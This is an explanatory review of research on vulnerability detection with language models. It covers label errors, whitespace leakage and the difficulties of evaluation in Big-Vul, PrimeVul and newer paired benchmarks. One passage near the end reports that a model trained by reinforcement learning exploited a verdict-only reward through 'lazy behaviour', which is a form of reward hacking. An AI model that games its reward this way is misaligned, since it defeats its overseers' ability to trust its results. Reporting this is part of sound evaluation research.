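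It is hard to predict which examples will help. With similar functions from the training data as examples, GPT-4 reached only 61.4%, far below its result with generic examples from the catalogue. *Exploring ChatGPT's Capabilities on Vulnerability Management* (2023) also found that random examples do not reliably improve results, and suggested that prompts in which the model first extracts general lessons from the examples may work better.

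A prompt affects, among other things, how readily a model reports a vulnerability. Adding three random examples raised GPT-3.5's recall from 0% to 41%. Yin's prompt had the opposite bias, with an instruction to answer "no" if uncertain. When Yin then contradicted gpt-3.5-turbo's correct "vulnerable" verdicts, the model withdrew nearly all of them. So a low F1 from a single prompt may only mean that the model's threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

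### Why the two studies point different ways

At first sight, GPT-4 went from an F1 of 29% in one study to 76% in the other. Most of that difference comes from the base rate. On the balanced test set, GPT-4 with its best prompt caught 79% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless ones. If it did the same on a set with Big-Vul's base rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones and its F1 would be about 25%:

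| | Vulnerable functions caught | Harmless functions flagged | F1 on the balanced set | F1 at Big-Vul's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 79% | 28% | 76% | 25% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 47% | 35% | 52% | 13% |

GPT-4's result is close to the 29% that Fu and colleagues reported, though the functions and prompts differed and the match is partly luck. By contrast, fine-tuned CodeBERT would score 13% at Big-Vul's base rate, whereas AIBugHunter's detector, also a fine-tuned CodeBERT, scored 94% on Big-Vul. The studies mostly disagree about how good CodeBERT is, and GPT-4 looks weak or strong depending on which version of CodeBERT it is compared with.

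One reason is the amount of training data, as CodeBERT had about 20 times as many labelled functions in the Big-Vul study. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Yin's detector also trained on most of Big-Vul and reached only 26%.

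## How flawed test data inflated the small models' scores

Several teams have fine-tuned essentially the same detector, a CodeBERT with about 125 million parameters, on Big-Vul, and their F1 scores range from under 30% to 94%. Network size cannot explain that range, which probably comes mostly from the data and how each team prepared them.

A fine-tuned model can pick up accidental patterns in its dataset, such as a difference in layout between the functions labelled vulnerable and the rest. If researchers test it on a random tenth held out from the same dataset, the test functions have the same patterns, so the model can score well without having learned anything about vulnerabilities.

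### Wrong labels

Big-Vul labels a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. Chen and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only 25% of these functions were really vulnerable, a figure that *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* repeats. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) put the share at 39% in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. For that study, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. They judged each function separately, agreed on 82% and settled the rest by discussion.

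| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul (Chen and colleagues' dataset) | 60% | 65% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | not checked |

The samples are small, and the two teams probably used different criteria for what counts as vulnerable, but both found that most of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong. Devign's labels were no more accurate in the first check, despite 600 hours of manual work. Its annotators sorted whole commits, and the dataset then labelled every function in a security-related commit as vulnerable.

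Risse and colleagues also recorded why 61 of the Big-Vul labels were wrong. In 29 cases, the developer changed the function only to match a fix elsewhere. For example, if a developer fixed `greet` by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls `greet` would need editing too, and the rule would label them all vulnerable. Another 19 functions had unrelated edits, such as new comments. In the other 13 cases, the dataset's makers picked the wrong commit.

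Wrong labels limit how well an honest detector can score. Suppose a detector flags exactly the functions that are truly vulnerable and nothing else. If 25% of the "vulnerable" labels are correct, its recall against those labels is 25% and its precision is 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 40%

With 39% correct labels, the same calculation gives 56%. A detector that scores above 90% on Big-Vul must therefore also be flagging most of the mislabelled functions. It has learned to recognise functions labelled vulnerable, whether or not they contain a flaw.

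Risse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the text of a single function is almost never enough to show whether it is vulnerable. Their three samples contained 151 truly vulnerable functions, and all of them needed information from outside the function to confirm the flaw, usually about the arguments it receives or the other functions it calls. They also tested 90 functions labelled harmless, and for 82 of them they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

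A function's text is still some evidence of whether it is vulnerable, even when certainty requires more context. A function that copies a string of unknown length into a 16-character buffer deserves more suspicion than one that adds two integers, and a detector could rank functions reasonably well on such evidence. But the evidence is too weak to justify an F1 above 90%.

### Copies and random splits

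Some test functions also appear in the training data. The PrimeVul paper compared every vulnerable function in Big-Vul's test set with the training set, ignoring differences in spacing, and found that 12.7% had an exact copy there. The share was 18.9% for CVEFixes and 3.3% for DiverseVul, which had already had duplicates removed but still contained copies that differed only in spacing. Big-Vul also contains identical functions with opposite labels.

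Copied functions alone cannot produce a score of 90%. A model that memorised all of them and flagged nothing else would have a recall of 12.7% and an F1 of about 23%, even with perfect precision.

Random splitting also leaks information in subtler ways. The training set can contain the repaired version of a function whose flawed version is in the test set. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions in one commit, and a random split scatters those functions across the training and test sets. A model trained on a random split also learns partly from code written after the functions it is tested on, whereas a detector in real use can learn only from past code.

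### The whitespace experiment

A C compiler ignores spaces at the start and end of a line, so `greet` does the same thing with or without its indentation. CodeBERT, however, receives the extra spaces as tokens.

Yin, Ni and Wang (2024), in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, found how much flawed data matters when they tried to explain a poor result for LineVul, the CodeBERT-based detector inside AIBugHunter. They reran LineVul on the data its makers had published and got an F1 of 90%, close to the original 91%. They then cleaned the code without changing its behaviour, and retrained and retested the model. They repeated the experiment with UniXcoder, another encoder with 125 million parameters.

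| Data | LineVul precision | LineVul recall | LineVul F1 | UniXcoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 95% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Blank lines removed | 93% | 79% | 85% | 85% |
| Comments removed | 93% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Leading and trailing spaces removed | 45% | 37% | 40% | 26% |

Removing blank lines or comments made little difference. Removing the spaces at the ends of lines cut LineVul's F1 by 50 points and UniXcoder's by 60.

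Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the way transformers attend to every token, including meaningless ones. That explains how a model can use indentation, but not why indentation helped it classify functions it had not seen. For indentation to help, the spacing must have differed systematically between functions labelled vulnerable and functions labelled harmless, probably because of how someone had extracted or stored the two groups. Indentation also gives models legitimate information about which statements belong to which block, but braces show the same thing, so this can hardly account for 50 points.

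The same paper reports an F1 of 27% for LineVul in its main comparison, while the 40% comes from LineVul's own data and training settings after the spaces had been removed. For the main comparison, the researchers made their own split, cleaned the code in all three ways, and discarded harmless training functions until 8,720 functions had each label. They left the test set at its natural ratio, with 1,090 vulnerable functions among 18,864. Training on balanced data makes a model predict far more flaws than such a test set contains, so LineVul raised too many false alarms. It caught 62% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 17%.

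### Whether the 94% came from the same data

AIBugHunter's 94% in the 2023 comparison may also depend on the telltale spacing. Its detector is LineVul fine-tuned on Big-Vul, and its score is close to the 91% that LineVul reached on the data with that spacing.

None of this shows which processed copy of Big-Vul Fu and colleagues used, so the connection is likely but unproven. They published their dataset, so someone could check by removing the spaces and retraining the detector.

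Seemingly small differences in data preparation change the score a great deal. PrimeVul fine-tuned CodeBERT on a public split of Big-Vul that it says LineVul also used, and got an F1 of 63%. The reason for the gap between that and LineVul's 91% is unclear.

### Word counts alone

Risse and colleagues tested how well a model could perform without information about word order in the code. They reduced each function to its word counts and used them to train a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the results with the best published scores they found and with the F1 from flagging every function, calculated from each dataset's base rate.

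| Dataset | Flagging everything | Word counts alone | Best published | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 9% | 86% | 96% | DeepDFA |
| Devign | 65% | 62% | 68% | SNOPY |
| DiverseVul | 10% | 11% | 48% | CodeT5 Small |

On Big-Vul, a classifier that cannot tell whether a length check comes before or after a copy gets within ten points of the best published detector. On Devign, the best published model's F1 is only three points higher than the F1 from flagging everything as vulnerable. A classifier based on word counts has a slightly lower F1 than flagging everything, and its accuracy is 63%, against 68% for PDBERT, an encoder trained on program dependencies.

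Word counts do contain some legitimate security information, since a function that calls `strcpy` is more likely to be vulnerable than one that doesn't. Risse and colleagues also acknowledge that they proved only that shortcuts are available, not that the published detectors use them. But word counts were useless on DiverseVul, so whatever made the 86% result possible on Big-Vul is not a general feature of vulnerable code.

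The word-count result is hard to reconcile with the whitespace experiment. LineVul reached only 40% without indentation, yet word counts, which normally discard indentation, reached 86%. The two teams may have used different copies of Big-Vul, or the counts may have included some trace of the spacing. Either way, the label in some versions of Big-Vul is far easier to predict than the difficulty of finding flaws would suggest.

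### PrimeVul

PrimeVul aims to remove these problems. It merges the security fixes in Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul, and leaves out Devign because many of its commits are unrelated to security. It removes duplicates after stripping spaces, tabs and line breaks, so a copy with different formatting no longer counts as a new function.

The researchers then applied their two stricter labelling rules. The first accepts a function only if the fix changed no other. The second accepts a function if the US National Vulnerability Database names it, or if the database names its file and the fix changed no other function there. The researchers checked 50 functions from each group by hand and found that 86% of the labels were right under the first rule and 92% under the second. The rules discard many real flaws, for instance when a fix changes several functions that the database does not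 name.

The oldest 80% of the functions are for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit always go in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones.

The researchers fine-tuned models on either Big-Vul or PrimeVul and tested them on both. After fine-tuning on Big-Vul, StarCoder2, a decoder with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

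| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63% | 4% | 21% |
| UniXcoder | 65% | 2% | 21% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 68% | 3% | 18% |

A detector that flagged every function in the PrimeVul test set would get an F1 of about 5%, which is better than the models trained on Big-Vul did. The models' drop in score from Big-Vul to PrimeVul somewhat overstates the problem, because the labelling rule, the base rate and the age of the code all changed at once. The last column gives a fairer comparison, since those models had learned PrimeVul's labels and base rate, but they still scored about a third or less of what they had on Big-Vul.

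F1 also makes the Big-Vul results look more useful than they are. To keep false alarms manageable, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of harmless functions. At that setting, CodeBERT missed 82% of the vulnerable functions on Big-Vul and 89% on PrimeVul.

### Pairs of flawed and repaired functions

PrimeVul also has 564 test pairs, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version that share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it labels the first vulnerable and the second harmless. A detector that recognises only the general look of risky code will label both versions the same and get the pair wrong.

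The researchers gave GPT-4 these pairs, first with two solved examples in the prompt and then with an instruction to reason step by step. The second prompt worked better, but GPT-4 still got only 12.94% of the pairs right, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. The fine-tuned models did worse, with CodeBERT at 1.8% and StarCoder2 at 2.3%.

| GPT-4's answers, reasoning step by step | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
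|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both called vulnerable | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both called harmless | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Both wrong | 8.3% | 24.7% |

The comparison with guessing makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because random answers differ within a pair about half the time, whereas GPT-4 usually gave both versions the same answer. When its answers differed, both were right in 73 pairs and both were wrong in 47. So it detected some difference between flawed and repaired code, but very little. Its accuracy averaged over both kinds of function was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

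These were the GPT models of early 2024, several generations behind the current ones. GPT-4 did badly even on data with mostly correct labels, so bad labels cannot be the only reason for its low score on Big-Vul in the 2023 comparison.

### Four datasets and 200 recent flaws

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) tested how well detectors trained on one dataset work on others. They trained LineVul and three other detectors on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. The datasets were Big-Vul, Devign, Juliet (a large set of artificial examples from a US government institute) and ICVul (a set of real functions whose makers filtered out suspicious commits). Lu and Lagaisse also removed duplicates between training and test sets.

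Here are the results for LineVul after training on Big-Vul. The last column again gives the F1 from flagging everything.

| Test dataset | Share vulnerable | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 6% | 97% | 86% | 91% | 11% |
| Juliet | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Devign | 46% | 63% | 1% | 1.9% | 63% |
| ICVul | 41% | 32% | 8% | 13% | 58% |

The 91% may not be a new measurement. Lu and Lagaisse report it as a whole number, unlike nearly all their other scores, and it matches the figure in the original LineVul paper.

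Part of the collapse comes from the decision threshold. A model trained on data in which 6% of functions are vulnerable flags a function only on strong evidence, and the proportion of vulnerable functions is six to eight times as high in the other three datasets. A lower threshold would have raised recall, but it would not have fixed the result on ICVul, where only 32% of the functions LineVul flagged were vulnerable, compared with the 41% expected from random flagging.

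Training LineVul on ICVul itself did not help either. The model then reached 44% accuracy on ICVul's test set, while a detector that never flagged a vulnerability would have reached about 59%. The small model therefore did no better than chance on a dataset with more careful labels, even after training on it.

For a test closer to real use, Lu and Lagaisse built a dataset called VentiVul from 200 flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards, 100 in the Linux kernel and 100 in Chromium, and checked each flaw and its fix by hand. The dataset includes every function they could extract from the affected files. Only 263 of its 13,326 functions (2%) are vulnerable. Lu and Lagaisse tested the LineVul and ReVeal detectors from the previous experiment without further training, and four open-weight models, released no later than April 2025, with prompts alone. Every model saw one function at a time.

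| Model | Total parameters | F1 | Flaws found | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | none | 3.9% | 100% | 0% |
| LineVul, trained on Big-Vul | 125 million | 6.9% | 38% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 billion | 3.7% | 9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 4.3% | 34% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3.1% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 4.1% | 20% | 4.2% |

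A flaw counts as found if the model flags at least one of the functions involved. The figures for the four open-weight models come from a prompt without examples, and answers the software could not read count as wrong. Adding solved examples raised Mistral Small's F1 to 5.4% and its share of flaws found to 46%, but made the other three models worse on all three measures. Asking the models to consider a list of security questions before answering had mixed effects.

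LineVul had the highest F1 in the table but was of little practical use. It found 92 of the 263 vulnerable functions and raised about 2,300 false alarms. All the flaws it found were in Chromium, and it detected none in Linux. When Lu and Lagaisse trained it on Devign instead, it flagged nearly every function in the set, including all the repaired ones.

This is weak evidence about large models in general. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and the two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used only about 3 billion or fewer per token. The researchers also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and limited every answer to 384 tokens. Some functions counted as harmless may have unreported flaws, which would make every model's precision look slightly worse than it is.

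### What remains of the small models' lead

GPT-4 never trained on the Big-Vul labels, so it could not learn that indentation or any other quirk went with the label "vulnerable". The wrong labels also lowered its score. If a perfect detector would score only 40% to 56% on Big-Vul, GPT-4's 29% is much closer to that than to AIBugHunter's 94%. It is still a poor result, and the pairs in PrimeVul also suggest that GPT-4 is poor at detecting vulnerabilities.

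The 65-point gap between the two is therefore a poor measure of how much better the small model was at finding flaws. Without the telltale spaces, LineVul scored between 27% and 40%, depending on the training set-up, about the same as GPT-4 or somewhat better. But the two models were tested on different functions, so these scores don't show which would do better on the same clean data.

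## Large and small models trained on the same vulnerability data

In 2025, Li and colleagues ran a fairer test than the 2023 comparison. They trained 18 models, from encoders of 125 million parameters to decoders of 34 billion, on the same labelled functions and scored them on the same new ones. They also prompted the decoders on those test functions, which helps separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

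### Training and test data

The training functions came from PrimeVul, which has stricter labels than Big-Vul. Li and colleagues grouped them by type of flaw, sorted each group by date and trained on the oldest 80%. This gave 5,431 vulnerable functions and 179,489 harmless ones. For the main comparison they kept a random sample of 5,431 harmless functions.

The new test set contained 25,536 C and C++ functions, 646 of them vulnerable, from commits to 99 projects between October 2023 and October 2024. Nearly all the models were pre-trained on older data, so those models could not have memorised the fixes.

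The test labels are probably less accurate than the training labels, because Li and colleagues say they assigned them using Big-Vul's simple rule. If 39% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, as Risse and colleagues found for Big-Vul, a detector that flagged exactly the truly vulnerable functions would have a recall of 39% and a balanced accuracy of about 70%, close to the best scores in the study. The scores are still useful for comparing models, but the label errors may hide real differences among the better ones.

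Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned the five small models and used rank-64 LoRA on nine open decoders. For prompting, they tried eight set-ups per model. The prompt contained either the code alone or the code plus a description of its syntax, function calls or data flow, each with and without four solved examples. The table gives each model's best result, which slightly favours prompting because they chose the best set-up by its test-set score.

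| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDBERT | 125 million | – | 71.3% |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | – | 68.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | – | 67.6% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | – | 67.0% |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | – | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 49.9% | 69.5% |
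| CodeLlama | 13 billion | 50.0% | 68.4% |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 51.6% | 65.7% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 54.2% | 68.1% |
| WizardCoder | 15 billion | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| WizardCoder | 33 billion | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| StarChat-β | 16 billion | 50.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 52.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 60.0% | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | undisclosed | 62.7% | – |

With 646 vulnerable functions, chance alone can move each score by about two points either way. PDBERT and the larger DeepSeek-Coder are therefore tied, although DeepSeek-Coder has 264 times as many parameters.

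GPT-4 and CodeBERT, the two models behind the 14,000-fold ratio in parameter count, have F1 scores of 7% and 13% on this data. Flagging every function would score 5%. CodeBERT still scores higher than GPT-4, but the gap is much smaller than the 65 points of F1 in the 2023 comparison.

### The same model prompted and fine-tuned

All nine open decoders improved after fine-tuning, by 9 to 20 points and 15 on average. Each model's size and pre-training were the same before and after, so neither can explain the gain. When prompted without fine-tuning, CodeLlama-13B labeled every function vulnerable, so its answers didn't distinguish vulnerable functions from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, it correctly labeled 58% of the vulnerable functions and 79% of the harmless ones.

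Some prompted models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 61% when the prompt described the data flow, but about 39% once Li and colleagues added solved examples. GPT-3.5 scored 22% with one set-up. If a model were really wrong that often, reversing its answers would make an excellent detector, so the more likely cause is that the scoring software could not read some replies as "yes" or "no".

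Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, separately because its training data ran to June 2024. They used only functions from July 2024 onwards and compared it with the other models on that subset. GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini but worse than most of the fine-tuned models. The subset covers about four months, so it may contain only about 200 vulnerable functions. The test is also weak evidence about larger reasoning models, because it used the small version of GPT-5 at medium effort.

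### Size within a family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in training data and design. The larger DeepSeek-Coder beat the smaller one by 8.4 points when prompted, but by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, after both were fine-tuned on 10,862 labelled functions. Size seems to have helped mainly when the model had to do an unfamiliar task from instructions.

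After fine-tuning, CodeLlama scored 69.5% at 7 billion parameters but 65.7% at 34 billion. Its recall dropped from 63% to 52%, while the share of harmless functions it classified correctly rose only from 76% to 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote more of the larger model's general knowledge. That is possible, but LoRA freezes the original weights, and the study did not test the explanation. The larger of the two WizardCoder models did better than the smaller, but its developers built it on DeepSeek-Coder and the smaller one on StarCoder, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

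### Equal size, different pre-training

PDBERT and CodeBERT have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet PDBERT scored 4.3 points higher. Increasing model size within a family never raised the fine-tuned score as much. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to PDBERT's training on program dependencies. PDBERT was clearly better at detecting memory buffer errors, numeric errors and race conditions, where tracking conditions and values through the code should help.

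PDBERT's extra pre-training also exposed it to C and C++, which CodeBERT had not seen, so some of its gain may come from familiarity with C rather than from the dependency tasks. GraphCodeBERT learned data flow from the same six languages as CodeBERT and scored only 0.6 points more, which supports this explanation. Training CodeBERT on the same C functions without the dependency tasks would show how much of the gain comes from C alone.

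The small models did this despite their 512-token limit. In 1,473 of 5,480 PrimeVul pairs (27%), truncation makes the vulnerable and repaired functions identical, so the model is trained on the same text with opposite labels. When Li and colleagues cut functions down to the lines most relevant to security, the small models improved by about 4% on average.

Most of the models remained sensitive to superficial changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. Negating the condition of an `if` statement and swapping its two branches lowered performance by an average of 15.8% across the small and large models that Li and colleagues tested. UniXcoder was the exception, losing only 0.1% on average over four kinds of rewriting.

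### Balanced training and the 7% precision

Training on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions makes a detector much readier to raise an alarm. These are the results for CodeBERT on the PrimeVul test set, which has 694 vulnerable functions among 23,144:

| CodeBERT's training data | Recall | Harmless functions passed | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,431 vulnerable, 179,489 harmless | 10.95% | 98.88% | 23.17% | 14.87% | 54.91% |
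| 5,431 vulnerable, 5,431 harmless | 70.75% | 75.48% | 8.19% | 14.68% | 73.11% |

The first version found 76 vulnerable functions and raised about 250 false alarms. The second found 491 and raised about 5,500. Their F1 scores were nearly the same because the second version's lower precision offset its higher recall, although the two detectors would be useful for quite different purposes. With balanced training, PDBERT's F1 even fell from 24% to 17%, while its balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 78%.

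On the newer test set, CodeBERT caught 51% of the vulnerable functions, passed 83% of the harmless ones and had a precision of only 7%. Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the true negative rate t:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − t))

The fraction of functions that are vulnerable, b, is 646 of 25,536, or 2.53%. CodeBERT flagged 328 of the 646 vulnerable functions (50.77%) and 4,164 of the 24,890 harmless ones (16.73%). Its precision is 328 / (328 + 4,164), or 7.3%.

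An alarm from this detector triples the odds that a function is vulnerable (50.77 / 16.73 = 3.03), but only from 1:38.5 to 1:12.7. To reach 50% precision at this base rate with the same recall, the detector would have to correctly classify 98.7% of harmless functions instead of 83%.

PDBERT, the best model in the study, had a precision of 8%. A developer using it would read about 12 flagged functions for every one labelled vulnerable.

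### A larger model that won on Java

In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Shestov, Levichev and colleagues (2024) report that a fine-tuned WizardCoder outperformed the smaller ContraBERT, an improved version of CodeBERT, on Java functions. They put WizardCoder at 13 billion parameters, but LoRA with a rank of 8 left only 25 million to train, fewer than in CodeBERT.

Their main measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random vulnerable function a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the measure does not depend on any cut-off.

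| Test set | Model | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 functions, about half vulnerable | ContraBERT | 0.66 | 68% |
| | WizardCoder | 0.69 | 71% |
| 4,567 functions, about 1 in 35 vulnerable | ContraBERT | 0.85 | 22% |
| | WizardCoder | 0.86 | 27% |

WizardCoder led on every measure, but by small margins. With 252 test functions, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gap between the models. Flagging every function in the balanced set as vulnerable would give an F1 of about 67%, nearly the same as ContraBERT's. AUC is higher on the larger set because the security fix never touched most of its harmless functions, which makes them easier to tell apart from the vulnerable ones.

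The researchers also checked whether WizardCoder did better only because it could read longer inputs. Cutting its input limit from 2,048 tokens to 512 left its AUC at 0.69. Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. On the larger set, WizardCoder's AUC was 0.75 when it was trained to predict every next token, with the label as the last token of each example, and 0.86 when it was trained only on the label. This 0.11 gain compares with a gain of 0.01 from a roughly hundredfold increase in model size.

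The large decoders in the 2025 study by Li and colleagues may have been undertrained, so the study's flat trend could understate the benefit of size. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for every model, and the factor α/r that scales LoRA's additions was 0.25. Shestov and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and a factor of 4.

### The same contest on five older datasets

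Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned four Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, along with CodeBERT and UniXcoder. These are the F1 scores on functions of up to 512 tokens, with the best of the four Llama models on each dataset:

| Dataset | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | Best Llama model | Flagging everything |
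|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 36% | 39% | 24% | 13% |
| Devign | 54% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Draper | 37% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| DiverseVul | 10% | 16% | 9% | 8% |
| Big-Vul | 13% | 12% | 87% | 9% |

The small models outperformed the Llama models on four of the five datasets. Jiang and colleagues trained on each dataset's natural mix of vulnerable and non-vulnerable code, which mostly led the Llama models to flag less code as vulnerable, so part of their deficit comes from the classification threshold.

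Formatting is a likelier explanation than size for the Llama models' large lead in the Big-Vul row. Li and colleagues note that the usual preparation of code for CodeBERT strips out indentation and line breaks. If Jiang and colleagues used it for the encoders but kept the formatting for the Llama models, only the Llama models received the telltale spaces in Big-Vul, which raised LineVul's F1 by 50 points.

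Jiang and colleagues also tested functions of 512 to 1,024 tokens, which were too long for the encoders to process in full. The Llama models could process them, but their predictions were not always useful. On the long functions in Devign, their best F1 was 59%, while labeling every function vulnerable would have scored 66%.

### Prompted models of several sizes

In *From Large to Mammoth* (2025), Lin and Mohaisen prompted 21 models, most of them open, including different sizes within several families. Each model received whole files instead of single functions. The main test set had 140 vulnerable Java files and their 140 repaired versions. Lin and Mohaisen concluded that larger models are not consistently better.

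Their measure makes that conclusion hard to assess. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Family | Parameters | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | 52% | 36% |
| | 13 billion | 41% | 35% |
| | 70 billion | 52% | 35% |
| CodeLLaMA | 7 billion | 32% | 51% |
| | 34 billion | 18% | 36% |
| | 70 billion | 33% | 21% |
| LLaMA-3 | 8 billion | 41% | 44% |
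| | 70 billion | 5% | 47% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 57% | 40% |
| | 7 billion | 58% | 44% |
| Flagging everything | | 67% | 50% |

LLaMA-3's F1 fell from 41% in the smaller model to 5% in the 70-billion-parameter model, because the larger model flagged only 4 of the 140 vulnerable files. But it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer on only 13 of the harmless files, so its balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the smaller model's. Nearly all the scores in the last column are below 50% because Lin and Mohaisen counted irrelevant replies as errors. One exception is the 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma, at 61%.

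The models also had different input limits. The largest CodeLLaMA could read only 2,048 tokens, while the smaller ones could read 16,384. Restricting the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to 2,048 tokens cut the share of vulnerable files it caught from 78% to 38%. Because the models differed in so many other ways, the study is weak evidence for or against an effect of size.

### Newer models on flawed and repaired functions

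In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) prompted seven models through an interface and 61 open models of 1.5 to 36 billion parameters with 1,000 pairs of functions. Each pair is one function before and after a repair. They scored each model by the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got exactly backwards, so a detector that flags functions at random scores zero however often it raises an alarm.

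| Model | Pairs right | Pairs backwards | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 points | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 points | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6 points | 61% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 because it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs. It was level with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on the difference. The best open model, which has 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

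Specialised training did not help the open models on this test. Seven checkpoints that their developers had tuned for security scored between −3 and +4 points. Cichoń and Dmitruk did no fine-tuning themselves. They used one prompt throughout, which may have lowered the scores of tuned models that expect a different format. VulnLLM-R-7B, a reasoning model built for this task, often gave its verdict in the wording of its training data. It got 7% of pairs right when software read the answer line and 12% when another model read the whole reply.

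### Training small models to reason

Several teams have tried to teach small decoders to write out an analysis before the verdict. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned with and without such reasoning. In one test, the reasoning reduced the share of repaired functions that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged from 94% to 65%. But it also made the models less likely to flag code in general, so they missed more real flaws, and their F1 was lower in almost every test.

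Good training examples are hard to produce. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that training on PrimeVul's original training set produced poor models, and that adding worked solutions to general mathematics, coding and science problems did not help. The paper also describes an attempt at reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the correct text. The reward depended on the final verdict, and the model exploited this by learning what the paper calls lazy behaviour. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which shares three authors with the 18-model study, identifies the same weakness in rewards that check only whether the verdict is right.

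That work also has the best result for a small model. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk's account of it, a prompted Qwen3-4B got 7.5% of pairs right when a judge also assessed the explanation, while a model with 4 billion parameters reached 21.1% after reinforcement learning. A prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters in total, got 22.5%. Training on the task therefore brought the small model close to the performance of one about 170 times its size, though both still failed on almost four pairs in five.

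Fine-tuned models still tend to give both halves of a pair the same answer. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), models from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 49% to 54% accuracy over the two halves, about what guessing would give.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

A model's internal vectors may contain more information about a flaw than its written answer does. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors inside 67 open models to identify the vulnerable function in each pair. For pairs of nearly equal length, it typically chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word counts. Accuracy over all pairs ranged only from 76% to 83% across the models, although their written verdicts differed widely.

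The classifier had mostly learned to recognise code that a repair adds, such as a length check. When the repair removed code, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%. It is therefore unclear how much information the vectors contain about vulnerabilities themselves.

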